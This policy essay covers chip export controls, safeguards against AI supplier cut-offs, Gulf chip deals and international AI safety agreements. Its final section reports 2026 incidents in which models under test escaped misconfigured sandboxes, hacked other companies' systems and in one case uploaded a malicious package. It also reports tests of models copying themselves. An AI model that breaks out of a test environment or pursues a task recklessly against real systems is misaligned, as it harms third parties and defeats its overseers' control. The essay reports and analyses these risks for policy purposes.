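In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the New York Federal Reserve and elsewhere used records of supply relationships to study how US export controls affected American suppliers. After the United States placed controls on a Chinese customer, its American suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not cover. Together, the suppliers lost $130 billion in stock market value. The study did not measure how much the Chinese firms spent on research.

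A different American policy, the Justice Department's China Initiative of 2018, made scientific cooperation with China riskier. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2023) compared Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans to similar researchers who had not. The first group's publications fell in quality, most of all in fields that Americans dominated. The policy slowed research, but it restricted collaboration rather than access to chips.

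China's own restrictions on rare earth exports around 2010 also show how industries respond to an embargo. Laura Alfaro and colleagues (2025) examined patents and trade and found that industries outside China that depended heavily on rare earths produced more inventions and exported more after the restrictions. Export restrictions can therefore redirect research, though using less of a mineral may be much easier than building an EUV machine.

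### Why nobody knows what would have happened otherwise

To isolate the effect of the chip controls, an economist would usually compare the companies they hit with similar companies they missed. If T is the average outcome for the first group and C for the second, the estimate is

(T after − T before) − (C after − C before).

Suppose research spending rises from 10% to 16% of sales at restricted firms and from 10% to 13% at the others. Comparing the two groups gives an estimated effect of 3 percentage points. But if the controls also frightened the other firms into spending more, and their share would otherwise have reached only 11%, the true effect on restricted firms is 5 points. Crosignani and colleagues found that suppliers dropped Chinese customers that faced no controls, which is good reason to expect that those firms reacted too.

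Restricted and unrestricted companies also differ from the start. American officials restrict companies because they are advanced or have military ties, and Beijing is likely to subsidise the same ones. China was also pursuing chip independence long before 2022, and set up its first large semiconductor fund in 2014. Some companies kept using foreign chips by renting them abroad or buying smuggled ones. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

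According to American Affairs, unlisted companies and selective leaks make Chinese progress harder to assess. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will hide both its strengths and its weaknesses.

### Faster self-reliance and less computing power

The case that export controls sped up China's self-reliance is strongest for chipmaking equipment. Chinese factories had little reason to risk a new domestic tool when an American one worked, until the controls made them consider what would happen if the American supplier left. Subsidies alone can't easily explain why the domestic share rose from 10% to 35% in three years, since Beijing had already been paying them for years. In effect, the embargo gave Chinese toolmakers the first customers that governments elsewhere try to provide through procurement.

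The case that the embargo deprived China of computing power is just as strong. Nvidia supplied 90% of China's AI computing before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, and domestic producers could not replace that supply quickly. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer that money had never been a problem for the company, but bans on advanced chips were. The loss has hurt China's models less than its hardware. The models trail American ones by only months, partly because developers found ways to train with less computing, and partly because some trained their models on the outputs of American ones.

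Both judgements can be true, since one concerns what China makes and the other how much computing power it can use. Suppose China would have installed 100 units of computing power in a year without controls, 10 of them domestic. With controls it installs 50, of which 20 are domestic. Its own output is then twice what it would have been, and its self-sufficiency is 40% instead of 10%, but its AI companies have half the computing power. Since 2025, some of the actual loss has resulted from Beijing's own choices.

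Whether the gain eventually outweighs the loss depends on how fast domestic supply grows. Goldman Sachs, in a forecast relayed by Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China’s advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks*, expects China's output of wafers at 7 nanometres or below to grow by 46% a year until 2035, and demand by 17%. If domestic factories met a share s of demand in 2025, they would catch up after

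t = ln(1/s) / ln(1.46/1.17) years.

That takes about seven years from a starting share of 20%, and about ten from 10%. The starting shares are guesses, and such growth would need many more lithography machines than Aishengna plans to build. Even on this forecast, China would be short of advanced chips into the early 2030s. If AI matters most to national power before then, the embargo will have harmed China greatly, however good its chip industry is afterwards.

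## Securing what is still bought abroad

Even China still relies on imported machines to make its best chips, and most governments will keep buying both models and chips from abroad. Six safeguards can limit the harm from losing a supplier, but only some of them work when the supplier's own government orders the cut-off.

| Safeguard | Threat it meets | If the supplier's government orders a cut-off |
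|---|---|---|
| Second supplier | One company fails, raises its prices or withdraws | Fails if the same government can command both |
| Stored open weights and machines to run them | Loss of a hosted service | Works until the machines wear out |
| Contract terms | The company changes or ends the service by choice | Mostly fails, because the company must obey the law |
| Government-to-government guarantee | A foreign government restricts exports | Works only if that government keeps its word |
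| Capacity shared among allies | Fire, attack or shortage in one country | Works, but every member may need it at once |
| Switching drills | A fallback that works only on paper | Work, because they test what the buyer controls |

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producing countries, plus an open-weight fallback. Buyers need to check that the suppliers are independent. In June 2026, businesses that reached Anthropic's models through large cloud platforms lost access when its direct customers did, because the order applied to the developer. Buying one model through two clouds therefore gives no protection against such an order.

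A ministry should store the weights of its fallback model itself, since a foreign government can close a download site as easily as a hosted service. It also needs the software that runs the model, a copy of the licence, and a digital fingerprint to show that nobody has altered the file.

Contract terms that the supplier fulfils in advance, such as monthly copies of the customer's data in a standard format, are more useful than a required notice period before a service ends. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself had only ninety minutes' notice of the June order, so a ninety-day notice clause would have been useless. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) argues that open standards and data portability make it cheaper to change supplier.

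A buyer can also ask for confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it, so that the cloud company can't read it. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) recommends this for sensitive work, though it costs extra and doesn't protect the buyer from being cut off.

Sharing capacity with allies protects against physical damage. According to CNAS, Iranian strikes in 2026 disabled two of Amazon's three data centres in the United Arab Emirates and disrupted banking and payments. Emirati rules on keeping data in the country had limited the use of backups abroad. Estonia avoids this problem by keeping copies of critical state data in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement that gives this "data embassy" legal protection like that of a diplomatic mission. Allies could store model weights and accelerators for each other in the same way.

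### A switching drill at a tax agency

Suppose a tax agency uses a hosted American model for four jobs. Its fallback, Kimi K3 running on 64 accelerators, the smallest group that Moonshot recommends, can answer 20,000 requests an hour. In the busy week before a filing deadline, engineers block the American supplier's service without warning the staff. The figures below are invented, except for the number of accelerators and the comparison in the last row.

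| Job | Normal requests an hour | What happens | Quality on the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking refund claims for fraud | 6,000 | Stops for 2 hours, then moves to the fallback | Catches 85% of false claims, down from 90% |
| Reading scanned documents | 9,000 | Stops for 6 hours, then moves | Misreads 4% of documents, up from 2% |
| Answering taxpayers' questions | 40,000 | Stops for 17 hours, then serves one request in eight | Slightly worse answers |
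| Searching the agency's software for flaws | Very few | Stops for 3 days, then moves | Perhaps 60% as capable |

In the first two hours, staff rule out an ordinary outage, find the official who can order the switch, and start the fallback. Fraud checks move first because the agency may never recover a refund it has paid to a criminal. Document reading takes four more hours because engineers have to rewrite instructions designed for the American model and test the results on documents with known answers.

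By then 54,000 documents are waiting. If work arrives at a rate r for h hours before the switch, and the fallback has capacity K for that work, clearing the backlog takes

r × h / (K − r) hours.

After the fraud checks, the fallback can read 14,000 documents an hour. The backlog of 54,000 documents shrinks by 5,000 an hour, so it takes about 11 hours to clear, and the agency can't start answering taxpayers' questions again until then. If engineers had prepared the new instructions in advance and moved this job after three hours, the question service could have reopened after about eight hours instead of 17, without extra chips. Restoring all four jobs in full would take three copies of the model.

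The extra reading errors would affect 180 documents an hour, so the agency also needs people to find and correct them. The 60% in the last row compares how far K3 and the leading American models got in the British and American simulated-attack test, so it is only a rough guide to how well a model finds flaws for a defender.

Drills also reveal dependencies that nobody recorded. For example, many document search systems turn text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and each model produces different numbers for the same text. If the supplier's model created the index, the agency has to process its whole archive again before another model can search it. The agency should repeat the drill after each major change of model, and at least once a year at peak load, because 64 accelerators might seem enough when demand is low.

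### The American AI Exports Program

The Commerce Department opened the American AI Exports Program to applicants in April 2026 to carry out President Trump's order on exporting American AI. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each group of companies to offer a package covering hardware and cloud, data, models, security and applications. American officials promote the approved packages abroad, give related export licences priority review, and refer buyers and sellers to sources of federal finance.

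In return, the buyer accepts a mainly American supply chain. The department presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of the hardware's value comes from the United States. It excludes Chinese companies as members, subcontractors or local partners, and rejects packages with Chinese open-weight models. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the hardware or the model in a package for its own country.

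The department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). By the time it approved the first 33 packages on 16 November, it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, with "SI" standing for "super intelligence". Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that a second phase, for single deals that need not cover every layer, would open for applications on 30 November.

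The US AI exports programme can make American technology easier to buy, but it doesn't make a cut-off less likely. None of its listed benefits is a promise to keep supplying the buyer, and approval of a package does not guarantee an export licence. A buyer that wants a Chinese open-weight model as a fallback will have to arrange it separately. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, also worry that the government might simply approve deals the industry would pursue anyway.

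Three days after the department named the first packages, it tightened its chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because buyers there might pass them on. American companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The rule therefore gives customers in these five countries a reason to rent computing from an American company instead of owning chips.

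### The UAE's partnership with the United States

The Emirates have gone further than most states in exchanging money and political alignment for access. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes how their main AI company, G42, removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and runs its own cloud inside G42's data centres. Under the two companies' agreement, G42 screens out Chinese customers.

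The United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a larger partnership in May 2025. Its centrepiece is Stargate UAE, a planned campus that could eventually draw five gigawatts of power. G42 provides the land, buildings and money, while American companies such as OpenAI and Oracle are expected to run the AI systems. A preliminary agreement reportedly allowed the UAE to import up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, of which 100,000 would go to G42 and 400,000 to American companies operating there. Chavez expected the export licences to ban Chinese technology and staff and to allow American inspections.

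The Commerce Department approved some chips for G42 in November 2025, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Middle East Institute, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia*, 2026). Only a first batch had arrived by July 2026, when the department put the UAE in the same export category as long-standing NATO allies.

According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), this removed the security conditions on earlier shipments, including limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres. The Emirates made no visible new concessions on China in return, though officials reportedly promised that G42 would become mostly American-owned. The November rule restored some of the lost control by restricting chip exports to data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

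Under the 2025 plan, American companies would control four-fifths of the chips, although all of them would be in the UAE. Washington could order those companies to stop serving Emirati customers. G42 could keep running its own fifth for years, but if it became American-owned, Washington would gain power over that share too.

Qatar's deal gives its national company a larger share but keeps American monitoring. It allows up to 300,000 chips through 2028, with 100,000 for the Qatari company and the rest for American-run data centres in Qatar (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

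### Can buyers believe a guarantee?

A government will probably keep a promise of supply as long as the officials who could break it expect to lose more than they gain by breaking it. The United Arab Emirates is investing to increase that expected loss. Joshi reports that the country has spent about $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024, and describes such commitments as a form of geopolitical insurance.

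The UAE's experience shows that this can work, but that the resulting access is insecure. The executive branch imposed the restrictions in 2023 and lifted them in 2026, so a later administration could restore them without new legislation. Just Security also points to financial ties between Trump's family and G42's royal owner through a cryptocurrency company. If those ties influenced the decision to lift the restrictions, the UAE's access could be at risk under the next president.

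Other countries have little reason to trust a verbal promise, since the June 2026 order applied even to close American allies. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, concludes that mutual leverage matters more than assurances when trust is missing. Using that leverage may work only once, because the other side will then look for new suppliers.

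Woodward and Rogoyski propose standing agreements with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies. These would make breaking a promise more politically damaging but could not prevent it. The US Defense Department already has security-of-supply arrangements with many allies, in which each side agrees to help the other get priority deliveries, and these are not legally binding.

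A guarantee is most believable when the supplier has already done the important part. Spare chips in an allied warehouse are better than a promise to deliver them. A developer could also leave a sealed copy of its model with a trusted third party in the buyer's country, which would release it if the buyer lost access. Software companies already use this arrangement, called escrow, for source code. The US government would have to approve the deposit before a crisis, and developers would worry about theft, so buyers may have to accept an older model.

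### Why Europe built Galileo

In the 1990s the United States offered GPS satellite navigation to everyone for free, and most EU countries were its NATO allies. But the American military controlled GPS, and until May 2000 it deliberately limited civilian accuracy to about 100 metres. The European Commission proposed an independent system, Galileo, in 1999.

In December 2001, US Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz objected in a letter to European defence ministers that Galileo's planned signals could interfere with military GPS. If the signals overlapped, American forces could not easily jam Galileo in a war without disrupting their own system. European governments approved the project anyway in March 2002, and two years later the two sides agreed on compatible signals. A plan for private companies to share the cost collapsed in 2007, so taxpayers paid for most of Galileo. The system began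 its first services in December 2016, 17 years after the proposal and at a cost of roughly €10 billion.

The comparison with AI holds in several ways. Allies still feared losing access, and Europe's determination to build its own system helped bring about an agreement. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that assurances are even less credible for AI, because private companies own the models and also answer to shareholders and creditors.

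Galileo was also most useful in combination with GPS. When it failed for about six days in July 2019, most users hardly noticed because their devices could still use GPS. Europe also still depended on foreign rockets to launch Galileo satellites. After Russia invaded Ukraine and withdrew its rockets, Europe paid the American company SpaceX to launch some in 2024. The satellites already in orbit kept working in the meantime, as installed accelerators would under a chip embargo.

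Users of foreign AI need more protection from being cut off than users of satellite navigation, but they can get it more cheaply, and both differences affect what a state should build. GPS satellites broadcast to everyone and have no way of identifying receivers, so it is hard to deny the signal to one country without affecting its neighbours. The supplier of a hosted model can see its customers' requests and block a single account. In 1999 the only other global satellite navigation system, Russia's GLONASS, was falling into disrepair, whereas any government can now download a capable open-weight model.

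The costs differ too. Galileo can serve another million users at almost no extra cost, while every additional AI request uses computing power. A frontier model also becomes outdated much faster than a navigation satellite. Galileo is therefore a good precedent for owning a fallback, but not for trying to match the frontier.

### Would a coalition still be dependent?

Joshi sees a supercomputer planned for India as a model for managed interdependence. The Emirati company G42 and the American chip company Cerebras agreed in February 2026 to set it up. The Emirates provide the money, Americans provide the chips, and the machine operates in India under Indian data rules. India gets computing power sooner than it could build its own chips. But G42 reportedly plans to own and operate such facilities for governments, so India could end up depending on G42 as well as on American chips.

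García-Herrero and Dutta compared seven economies on 11 layers of AI production and seven means of governing AI. They found the EU and India strong on governance but weak on production, and Taiwan the reverse. They propose that such economies specialise, each contributing what it does best under shared rules, with a pool of computing power as a fallback.

This would also avoid duplicating work. *The Sovereignty Trap and Other Lessons* (Kennedy, Botting and Kucik, 2026) summarises a private discussion in which participants warned that countries building complete stacks could lose a decade reinventing what others already have.

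Countries that depend on Nvidia's chips would still depend on them after forming a group. García-Herrero and Dutta accept this, but argue that a shared fallback makes the dependence reversible. Members could keep their critical services running during a cut-off while they negotiate, instead of accepting whatever terms would restore access.

This reply holds only if the pool is large enough. Suppose five countries would each need 200 accelerators in an emergency, and they share 400. If each has a separate 10% chance of an emergency in a given year, the chance that three or more have one is below 1%, so the pool will almost always be enough. But if a single American order cuts off all five, each gets 80 accelerators, or 40% of what it needs. Sharing therefore saves a lot of hardware when the pool only has to cover local emergencies such as fires and missile strikes. To cover an American cutoff,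 the pool has to be nearly as large as five separate ones, and the savings come mainly from sharing engineers and buying in bulk.

A coalition could also use its members' chokepoints as leverage, such as Dutch EUV machines, South Korean high-speed memory, and Japanese chipmaking tools. But if the Dutch government withheld machines to help Portugal regain access to a model, Dutch companies would bear most of the cost. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance also expects that Washington might offer individual countries separate deals to prevent an independent bloc. The Gulf agreements show how attractive such deals can be.

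A coalition may also cut off one of its members. After Britain voted to leave the EU, it lost its place in developing Galileo's secure government signal, although it had put about £1.2 billion into the programme. The British government considered building its own system for £3 billion to £5 billion, then abandoned the plan in 2020. Countries that pool AI capacity should therefore agree at the start how much notice a departing member gets and which machines it can keep.

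## Guarding against the dangers of AI itself while building it

Second suppliers and fallbacks protect a country from losing access to AI, but not from the harm AI can do while it is running. A state that trains its own frontier models takes on more of this danger because it runs powerful new systems before anyone fully understands them. A broad security concept has to cover that harm as well as dependence on foreign technology.

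### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

Misuse by small groups means a criminal gang or a lone extremist using a model to do what once took a team of experts. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University report on the subject, describes a test by the American research organisation RAND. Three models from 2024 gave fairly accurate guidance on a laboratory technique for producing a known virus. The test measured what a model might make possible, and Xiao Qian, a co-author of the report, says evidence of real misuse is still at an early stage.

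Evidence is stronger for hacking. In November 2026, attackers hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports Burnham's view that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the attackers had used AI tools, though the investigation was not finished.

Developers test whether a model can hack by letting it try, usually on a simulated network. If that network has an unnoticed connection to the internet, the test can turn into a real attack.

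Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend and nobody can stop or correct it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said at a UN meeting in September 2026 that serious risk requires three conditions at once: a misaligned goal, enough capability to pursue it, and surroundings that let the system act. According to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), he considers it "almost certain" that AI will get through people's defences if it keeps improving and nobody solves the problem of misaligned goals.

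The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute gave Burnham a similar warning in a letter of 29 November. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently behave as its developers intend. This identifies a missing safeguard but doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is, which researchers disagree widely about.

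### Who tests for each danger

| Danger | China | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by small groups | A national framework warns of help with weapons, and Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for it | The June 2026 order covers hacking, which the NSA tests, and CAISI also tests biology | The AI Security Institute tests hacking, chemistry and biology |
| Accidents during testing | General rules on reporting cyber incidents | The AI Action Plan asks agencies to prepare for AI incidents | A bill would require data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours |
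| Loss of control | The framework makes preventing it a principle, and Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for early signs | The Action Plan supports research on controlling AI, but developers have no federal duty to test for it | The AI Security Institute tests for early signs |

China's main guidance is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024 and expanded a year later. The first version warned that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that it might one day acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The second version covered the weapons risk in more detail. Companies are not legally required to follow the framework.

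Li Qiang, who also co-wrote the Tsinghua report, explains that China has no single AI law and relies on a patchwork of rules for data, networks and biosecurity. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law called for stronger monitoring of AI risks. Companies have also made voluntary promises, and in July 2025 eighteen of them disclosed measures such as red-team testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

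Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, goes further than the official framework. It and Concordia AI proposed "red lines" for misuse and loss of control in July 2025. The lab then tested recent models for abilities such as deception and copying themselves, and concluded that none had crossed a red line.

In early 2025, Chinese institutions also set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and research institutes that includes Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Xiao presents it as China's counterpart to the national safety institutes that other countries founded after Britain's 2023 AI summit. It gives foreign scientists a point of contact, but it has no known power to inspect models before release.

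Xiao criticises Western governments for making cooperation harder by moving from AI safety towards AI security, and cites the British institute's change of name in 2025. The criticism fits American policy better than British policy, because the British institute still tests for loss of control. For example, it tests whether models can complete the steps needed to copy themselves to another computer. By its count, their success rate on such tasks rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The tasks were simplified and took place in a controlled setting, and a model that can copy itself may have no tendency to do so.

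The table's weakest row is on accidents. None of the three governments has publicly assigned anyone to inspect a developer's test environment before an experiment begins. Britain's planned reporting rule would apply only after an attack. The government has so far promised only to review whether the bill should cover its own services, so the pensions department might remain outside it.

### Models that left their test environments

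In 2026, models from four American companies got into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems in July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four more cases, which Anthropic disclosed between 30 July and 9 September. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

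CNN reported in August 2026 that an AI model from Meta had also hacked another company during testing. In September 2026, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies in the first known breakout by Google's AI.

Bengio's three conditions help explain the Anthropic cases. The models were capable enough to break in, and the configuration mistake gave them the opportunity. Their goals were also at least partly at fault, since Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Anthropic was judging its own models, but it had little to gain from calling their behaviour misaligned.

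These were accidents involving some loss of control, and nobody was trying to misuse a model. A policy aimed only at criminals and foreign enemies would have missed them. So would a test of the finished product, because the harm came from the testing. British government testers reported a separate case that is not among Anthropic's four, so a state institute needs secure test facilities as much as a company does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which scientists published in July, includes secure evaluation facilities among its priorities.

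The country that develops a model can be the first exposed to its dangers. Developers test models before release, when foreigners do not yet have them, and often use networks and cloud services that domestic companies share. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States. This is only a tendency, because someone in any country can download a package from a public repository. But a government that starts a frontier programme should assume that the first serious mistake could harm its own companies and hospitals, and should pay for isolated test networks and outside inspections from the beginning.

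### The argument that national programmes worsen a race

Critics of national frontier programmes argue that every new developer adds another place where an accident can happen. If each developer has a 2% yearly chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one is about 6% with three developers and about 18% with ten. These figures assume that newcomers are as dangerous as the leaders. If the other seven trail the frontier and each has a chance of only 0.2%, the combined chance for all ten is about 7%.

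More rivals also leave less time for testing. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to spend another month on tests. Waiting is in its interest only if

Δq × H > r × V,

where Δq is the reduction in the chance of an accident, H is what an accident would cost the developer, r is the chance that a rival gets ahead during the month, and V is the value of being first. With invented figures of 1% for Δq, $50 billion for H and $2 billion for V, the tests are worth $500 million. If there is one rival with a 10% chance of getting ahead, waiting costs $200 million, and the developer tests. With five such rivals, r rises to 41% and the cost to about $820 million, so it releases the model early.

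The same calculation shows why liability matters. If the developer would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, the tests would be worth $50 million to it, and it would skip them even if it had only one rival.

Companies' behaviour partly supports this argument. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. In the same month, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to limit access to Mythos is evidence against the argument, since the company gave up sales while rivals were close behind.

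Evidence that governments cause such pressure is thinner. South Korean officials did cite Mythos to justify moving to a larger frontier project, so one country's progress in a dangerous ability helped persuade another to spend more. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in consultations that drew over 1,500 submissions, governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most others chose safety. But capacity can include the skill to test models, so this ranking does not prove that governments want a race.

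The last part of the argument is that competitors keep secrets and so repeat each other's mistakes. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025, but *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the two companies nearly agreed to do so again in 2026 and then did not. National programmes could make this worse, because officials can classify an accident that a company would have had to explain to its customers.

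But openness can make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that choose how much safety to give up in order to win. More teams and greater hostility between them could increase the danger. Knowing more about each other's capabilities could also increase it, because a team that learns it is slightly behind has a reason to take more risk. The model is highly simplified, but it suggests that rivals should share accident reports and containment methods before they share details of their progress.

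### Replies from supporters of national programmes

Supporters answer that a country with no experts of its own has to trust what foreign suppliers say about their models. The British institute's work on Kimi K3 and its measurements of the gap between open and closed models are good evidence for this, because they gave the government information it did not have to get from a developer. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the institute with keeping Britain informed about both American and Chinese progress.

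But Britain got this expertise without a state-funded frontier model. The institute hires people who can test models, some of whom learned to do this at private laboratories. Its example is therefore a much stronger argument for spending tens of millions of dollars a year on evaluation than for spending billions on training. A modest training programme might still help, because engineers who have trained a model know more about where hidden faults can arise.

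Another reply is that depending on one or two dominant suppliers is also dangerous. If most hospitals and banks run on one model, a single flaw can affect all of them at once. A dominant developer, or the government that controls it, also gains power over everyone else. Xiao, writing about closed models, similarly warns that concentrating capability in a few technology giants may itself be a systemic risk. In the Chatham House article *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) takes Anthropic's warning about loss of control seriously but argues that nobody should use it to entrench American laboratories or escalate rivalry with Beijing.

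The June 2026 cutoff is strong evidence that having few suppliers makes access insecure, but the evidence that having more would make AI safer is weaker. Regulators can watch three developers more easily than thirty, and the incidents at four large American companies show that competition does not prevent companies from making the same kind of mistake. A country can also reduce its dependence on one model by keeping an open-weight fallback, without adding another frontier developer.

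The racing argument is therefore strongest against programmes that try to match the leaders, such as South Korea's planned $3.5 billion project. It is weak against a ministry that adapts an existing model for a national language. But the ministry still has to consider misuse before publishing the model's weights, because it can't recall them afterwards.

### What rivals have agreed or discussed

Chinese and Western scientists have found it easier to agree than their governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began in Oxford in 2023. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called for emergency planning and research on verifying safety claims. The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. Participants included Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang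 Yaqin.

Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) reproduces the London statement in both languages. The signers forecast that within a year, attackers with minimal resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. They recommended that:

- leading AI countries develop their own capacity to test models for hacking and biological misuse;
- governments and developers agree on hacking thresholds that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay;
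- a legal compact contain these thresholds, so that they do not rest on voluntary promises alone;
- trusted defenders get early access, while companies that make DNA screen all orders for dangerous sequences.

The attack on Britain's pensions department would support the forecast only if investigators confirm that the attackers had help from AI and were not working for a state. In the English version of the statement, the signers ask states to "commit to prevention efforts", while in the official Chinese translation they ask states to commit to working together on prevention, a difference that matters to diplomats. The statement does not bind any government or limit training, and it mentions loss of control only as a later danger.

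Talks between the American and Chinese governments have been slower. The first official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, led to no substantial progress before the process stalled, according to Zheng Lefeng, a contributor to the Tsinghua report. The two presidents did agree in November 2024 that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. At a Beijing summit in May 2026, the governments agreed to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). AI was again on the agenda when Xi visited Washington in September.

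Former American officials told Chow that such talks give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. That gives Americans a reason to attend, but it may also make Chinese officials say less. In the Tsinghua report, Qi Haotian of Peking University proposes small steps that need less trust, such as each country separately adopting the same safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

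Other governments spoke out more after the testing incidents. On 21 September, leaders of more than 20 countries asked for binding safety measures, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), their appeal as published by the President of the Republic of Finland, cites AI systems that had got around testing safeguards. Two days later, the heads of leading AI companies also asked the UN for regulation, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). In October, some 400 scientists called for a global oversight body, The News International reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026).

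The Paris Call of 9 November brought governments and developers into one agreement. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and drops the Japanese company Sakana AI.

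The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public store of non-sensitive test results. They also want faster warnings about serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Developers commit to building mechanisms that can shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use, when the 2026 accidents happened. Governments recognise a need for clearer liability when AI does large-scale damage, including across borders. If governments acted on this, it would raise H in the testing sum and give developers a stronger reason to wait.

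The Paris Call has large gaps. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. It sets no deadlines, penalties or common limit on acceptable risk, and it promises outside evaluation only "where appropriate". The signatories agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for sharing information about incidents would help. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticised the call for having no means of enforcement. The call also does not cover military AI or customers who lose a service when a developer shuts a model down. A ministry that depends on a hosted model therefore still needs a fallback in case the developer shuts it down, even if everyone agrees that the shutdown is justified.

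Three weeks later Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to conclude during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The compact would have four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

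The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could reach the countries that the Paris Call did not. For now it is only a proposal, without thresholds or penalties. Burnham has asked the AI Security Institute to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and has offered the Institute's expertise to other countries. The latest Budget also provides £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-based cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

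The British government has put off giving itself the power to enforce its own guardrails. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers want international agreement before they introduce a dedicated AI law. Until then, a developer can refuse to let the institute test its models.
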